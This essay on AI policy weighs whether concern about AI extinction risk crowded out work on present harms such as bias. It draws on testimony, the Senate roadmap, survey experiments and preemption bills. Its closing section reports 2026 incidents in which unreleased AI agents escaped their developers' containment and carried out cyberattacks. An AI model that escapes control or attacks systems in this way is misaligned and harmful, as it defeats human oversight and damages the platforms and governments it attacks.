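Much of the groundwork was never laid, and some of it was undone. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned NIST's institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to focus mainly on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Both governments moved away from the broad meaning of safety that CDT's coalition had asked NIST to keep. But officials presented the changes as good for security and the economy, so the changes are weak evidence that fear of extinction displaced concern about bias.

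In a February 2026 interview with Washingtonian, Givens said that the US federal agencies that protect consumers, workers and families were "under sustained attack" and that CDT now spent a lot of time explaining why they mattered. She also worried that the government was pooling personal data for purposes such as immigration enforcement while firing the privacy officers and inspectors general who would normally oversee this.

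Her main subject was much the same as in 2023. She said that AI tools now influenced who got a job, a loan or public benefits, with very little openness about how they worked, and that "nobody's talking about it". She also said she preferred to judge AI one use at a time, which fits the use-specific laws she had proposed to the Insight Forum. The interviewer did not ask about frontier models or existential risk, and she did not bring them up. The interview appeared months before that summer's incidents with AI agents, so it can't show how she reacted to them.

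She also said CDT was working in Republican and Democratic states whose lawmakers wanted technical help with AI legislation. That work gives CDT a stake in the dispute over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones. In July 2025, the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state regulation of AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In December, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at a single national policy (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Gizmodo reported that it would also give the renamed American institute $300 million to evaluate frontier models.

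The two agendas could conflict here, because Congress would gain powers over frontier AI while states might lose laws that protect people from present harms. In a coalition letter, Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026), opponents predicted that companies would claim nearly every state AI law, including laws on civil rights and consumer fraud, regulated the "development" of AI. A state attorney general with a small budget might then decide not to sue. The opponents still thought Congress should consider the draft's proposals on audits, without the preemption. Bullock (2026), writing from the frontier-safety side, reached a similar verdict in *Congress Should Do Something*. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of its effect on state laws.

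The pattern returned in September, when, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, senators negotiated a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two days after that report, a wide coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking them to set binding federal standards, require independent audits and preserve strong state laws. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), was signed by the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. It said that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", although Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had joined CDT in 2024 in calling the evidence on existential risk speculative.

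CDT's name is missing from its alphabetical place in that letter's list. Organisations stay off joint letters for many reasons, so its absence does not indicate that it opposed the demands. CDT's work with state lawmakers is a reason to expect it to resist a broad override, but it is not a position on either draft.

Givens discussed AI policy again after the midterm elections, in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, published on 6 November (Hendrix, 2026). Asked what would endure from the results, she said people felt that neither the economy nor the government was working for them. She said they kept hearing that a "massive transformation" was coming while lawmakers "sit idly by" without providing meaningful guardrails. In that opening answer she did not separate frontier risks from present ones. She was still asking for "concrete actions", three years after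 she had pointed senators to "concrete issues" they could act on that day, in June 2023.

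## What did safety-focused people answer, and does the evidence show crowding out?

No prominent safety-focused writer seems to have answered Givens by name. Safety-focused writers have replied either to the argument, which she shares with many others, that governments should deal with present harms first, or to the stronger complaint that talk of extinction stops governments from doing so. Givens did not make the stronger complaint in her 2023 testimony, so a good answer to it may not address her argument.

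### Matheny at the March hearing

Givens and Jason Matheny of RAND testified together before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 8 March 2023, which was the nearest thing to a direct encounter between her and a safety-focused speaker. Matheny said AI posed "grave security challenges for which we are currently unprepared", and named new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons. He thought governments would struggle with these because private companies drove the technology and employed most of the experts, and because malicious use was hard to tell from harmless use.

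Several of Matheny's eight proposals had no counterpart in Givens's opening statement. For example, he wanted the government to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and how people use it, and to spend more on defence against engineered pathogens. Their proposals also overlapped. Both wanted to use federal purchasing to raise standards and gave NIST a large role, and Matheny wanted any regulatory framework to weigh civil liberties alongside national security.

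Matheny and Givens differed in emphasis. When Gary Peters, the chairman, asked about biological weapons, Matheny said he worried that states might use AI to design pathogens that target particular ethnic groups. Peters then asked Givens about biometric data, and she talked about stolen faceprints and about people who cannot get government services because their phones can't take a good enough selfie. Neither suggested that the other's problem should wait. Matheny's opening statement did not mention extinction, so he was not answering the argument that extinction risk should rank lower.

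### Do the two problems have the same causes?

Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, replied to the distraction complaint in TIME that August. They called the choice between ongoing harms and emerging risks a "false dichotomy", arguing that both have the same causes.

One cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Brauner and Chan's example was a health-care algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending to estimate need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. The Dutch tax authority adopted automated risk profiles to be more efficient and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan expected the same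 pressures to push companies into deploying far more powerful systems before testing them properly.

The accountability argument is stronger than the technical one, which covers fewer present harms than it seems to. A cloned voice that fools a parent and a face-recognition system that picks a protester out of a crowd are both doing exactly what their users want. Even problems with the same cause may need different solutions. Once someone notices that spending is a bad measure of need, engineers can choose a better one, but that won't help them with a system that can hide what it is doing. Brauner and Chan conceded that work on the two problems sometimes differs, but they still wanted independent audits, public oversight of computing power and more money for safety research outside industry, all of which could help with both.

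Others on the safety side also declined to choose between present harms and existential risk. Stuart Russell (2023), a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, told senators in July that rules should adapt to growing risks "while responding to present harms". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the social and political damage from existing systems could make other existential risks worse. If that is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, though not necessarily the most effective kind.

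### The size of the catastrophe

Another reply accepts that the risks compete and holds that extinction should take priority because so much is at stake. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who thought bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently" but ranked the replacement of humans by smarter machines as a more serious threat. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, an essay written partly against *Nature*'s editorial, summarizes the principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

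About eight billion people are alive, so a one percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives, even without counting future generations. That is far greater than any present harm from AI.

But this argument is about the size of the problem, and legislators need to know what a given law would achieve. Suppose a bill would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million. It would save 8,000 lives on average, which would easily justify a few weeks of committee work. But it may save nobody if its drafters have misunderstood how dangerous AI systems will behave. A rule against arresting people on a face match alone could do much less good, but it is much more likely to work. So the size of the risk is a strong reason to give extinction serious attention, but a weaker reason to pass any particular bill.

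Critics can respond that money and legislative time are finite. A committee that spends a morning on pathogens can't spend that morning on hiring software. AlgorithmWatch makes a moderate version of this complaint in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The group takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that artificial general intelligence gets "outsized attention" while highly capable existing models already need governing.

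### Is attention zero-sum?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says he leans towards the safety side, treats the quarrel mainly as a competition for attention and resources. He found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from people working on AI ethics, his term for the study of present harms, though he had expected them from both camps.

He then asked whether their fear was justified. If there is a fixed pool of attention for AI's effects on society, any attention safety gains must come from ethics. But alarm about extinction might also enlarge the pool, and some of the extra attention could spill over to ethics. Suppose ethics has 80 percent of the pool and safety 20, and safety's share then doubles to 40. Ethics ends up with more attention than before if the pool has grown by more than a third, and with less if it has grown by less than that. The extra attention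 might also come from subjects unrelated to AI. Häggström recognised that this is an empirical question and cited two early attempts to answer it. In one, a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, people first exposed to AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems.

The other was by Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and also placed himself nearer the safety camp. In late 2023 he looked for signs that the spring's surge of interest in existential risk had hurt work on current harms. He used five kinds of evidence: new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism.

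Grunewald mostly found no damage. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and prominent critics of AI companies gained followers faster than before. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The clearest sign of damage was the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald gave this less weight because an international meeting is a natural place to discuss global dangers.

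Grunewald's search analysis was more ambitious but less reliable. He estimated that when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He passed over one exception, an estimated fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", whose margin of error excluded zero. All these figures depend on a causal model that he admitted was inaccurate.

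The larger problem is that ChatGPT had increased interest in everything about AI. Work on present harms could have gained followers and grants in 2023 and still gained less than it would have without the extinction statement, and Grunewald had no way to measure that difference. Grants also take months to arrange, so some of the money may reflect decisions made before the surge. His evidence counts against a collapse in support for work on present harms, but he could have missed a modest loss.

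### The survey experiments

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

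As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 means that chance alone would seldom produce such a result.

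| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If fear of extinction distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but six of the seven are positive. The exception came from the second study, where people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result only just missed statistical significance, but the drop was less than 5 percent of the scale's range and didn't reappear in the larger third study. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than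 the one in their title.

Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They thought the two would be about equally significant if they happened, which suggests that many were not picturing the death of everyone. The experiments measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to months of coverage. The ratings also required no trade-off, so someone could mark both discrimination and extinction as serious.

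Legislators can't do that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, makes the same distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A senator's agenda depends on committee calendars, party leaders and the people who get meetings, as well as on voters' opinions. Voters who worry about biased software may still vote on inflation. The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

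### The Senate roadmap

The Senate's plan for AI is a useful case because people focused on present harms and people focused on existential risk both wanted something from it. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Chuck Schumer, published the plan as a roadmap on 15 May 2024, after the nine Insight Forums. Givens and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, had attended the same forum. Most of the forums covered matters such as jobs, elections, privacy and high-impact uses of AI. One was on safeguarding against AI risks and another on national security.

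The senators' firmest request was for Congress to reach at least $32 billion a year in funding for AI innovation outside defence. On discrimination, they acknowledged that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and encouraged committees to explore how AI might affect parts of the population differently. They also encouraged committees to define artificial general intelligence better, estimate its likelihood and risks, and then develop a policy framework. Roll Call reported that the senators did not mention extinction risks, though their introduction referred to "potential doomsday scenarios".

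Civil rights groups were scathing about the Senate's AI roadmap. In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called it a treadmill. The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias" in it, two of them in the appendix. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute thought the forums had been a stalling tactic that diverted momentum for regulation into an industry-dominated process.

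The civil rights advocates did see crowding out, but they blamed business. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told Roll Call that the senators had focused "almost solely" on investment that would bolster Big Tech. Overton thought the senators cared more about deepfake advertisements attacking politicians than about bias. None of the civil rights advocates in Miller and Hendrix's collection blamed fear of extinction. The complaint about "apocalyptic risks" came from Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, who wanted Congress to concentrate on preserving innovation and on empirical challenges. He objected to new export controls and to treating some AI systems like nuclear secrets.

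Givens also responded, saying that the senators had rightly acknowledged key risk areas but that after a year of work Congress needed to act on them. She said it was "not enough to focus on investments in innovation", and that the test would be whether the group delivered on its promised guardrails. She had a good opportunity here to say that existential risk had taken up the Senate's time, but she pointed to the focus on investment instead.

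Safety advocates were divided over the Senate's AI roadmap. Tegmark (2024) applauded the senators in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* for recognising the risks of artificial general intelligence and asked for faster action. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) also welcomed the plan. But the Center for AI Policy's director said the roadmap had "no destination", and the center complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), much as Givens had, that a year of listening had produced no draft legislation.

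If one agenda had crowded out the other, its supporters should have gained more than this. Tegmark got recognition, which the civil rights groups barely got, but neither got a bill. Someone could still argue that the prominence of extinction risk in 2023 helped company heads get access to lawmakers, whom they then lobbied for investment. That would be an indirect kind of crowding out, and the roadmap alone can't rule it out.

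### Present and future after the 2026 incidents

In 2024, Häggström proposed dropping the term "long-term" for existential risk, because many experts by then expected the decisive advances within ten years. The division between present and future risks has since become harder to defend. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how companies' experiments with unreleased models led to cyberattacks in summer 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States.

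Safety advocates can fairly say that these incidents vindicate the warnings. Before any customer had used the agents, they did things their developers had not intended, outside the systems meant to contain them. Critics in 2023 treated loss of control as speculation, but lawmakers who were waiting for a documented case now have one.

The incidents also fit Givens's argument. They had identifiable victims, and MacCarthy and Beier blame testing procedures that were inadequate to prevent "foreseeable harm". A regulator doesn't need a theory of superintelligence to require companies to test dangerous software safely. On this reading, frontier AI has joined hiring tools and face recognition as a concrete issue Congress can act on today, and the way to deal with it is through familiar rules, inspections and liability.

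Both readings are reasonable because the incidents settle only part of the disagreement. They show that advanced systems can escape their developers' control, but not that people would be unable to stop a more capable system, which would have to be true for a break-in to lead to extinction. Sorting risks by how well grounded they are, as Grunewald had suggested, now works better than sorting them by date, because wrongful arrests and runaway test agents are both documented, while extinction remains an inference from what future systems might do.

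Some people who work on civil liberties have already started to address frontier risks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, quoted by MacCarthy and Beier, wants safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Givens has joined a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *On AI Safety and Governance*, about how the White House's superintelligence task force and the leading companies are handling these risks.

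The incidents may also have increased competition for attention. In *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (September 2026), Hendrix listed reports of AI-assisted missile building, a possible attempt to make biological weapons and another attack by a swarm of agents, and remarked that any of several such stories might have filled a news cycle in earlier years. If stories about frontier AI now displace one another from the front page, a story about a biased benefits system is unlikely to appear there. The studies by Grunewald and by Hoes and Gilardi ended before these incidents, so they can't show whether coverage of present harms has since fallen.
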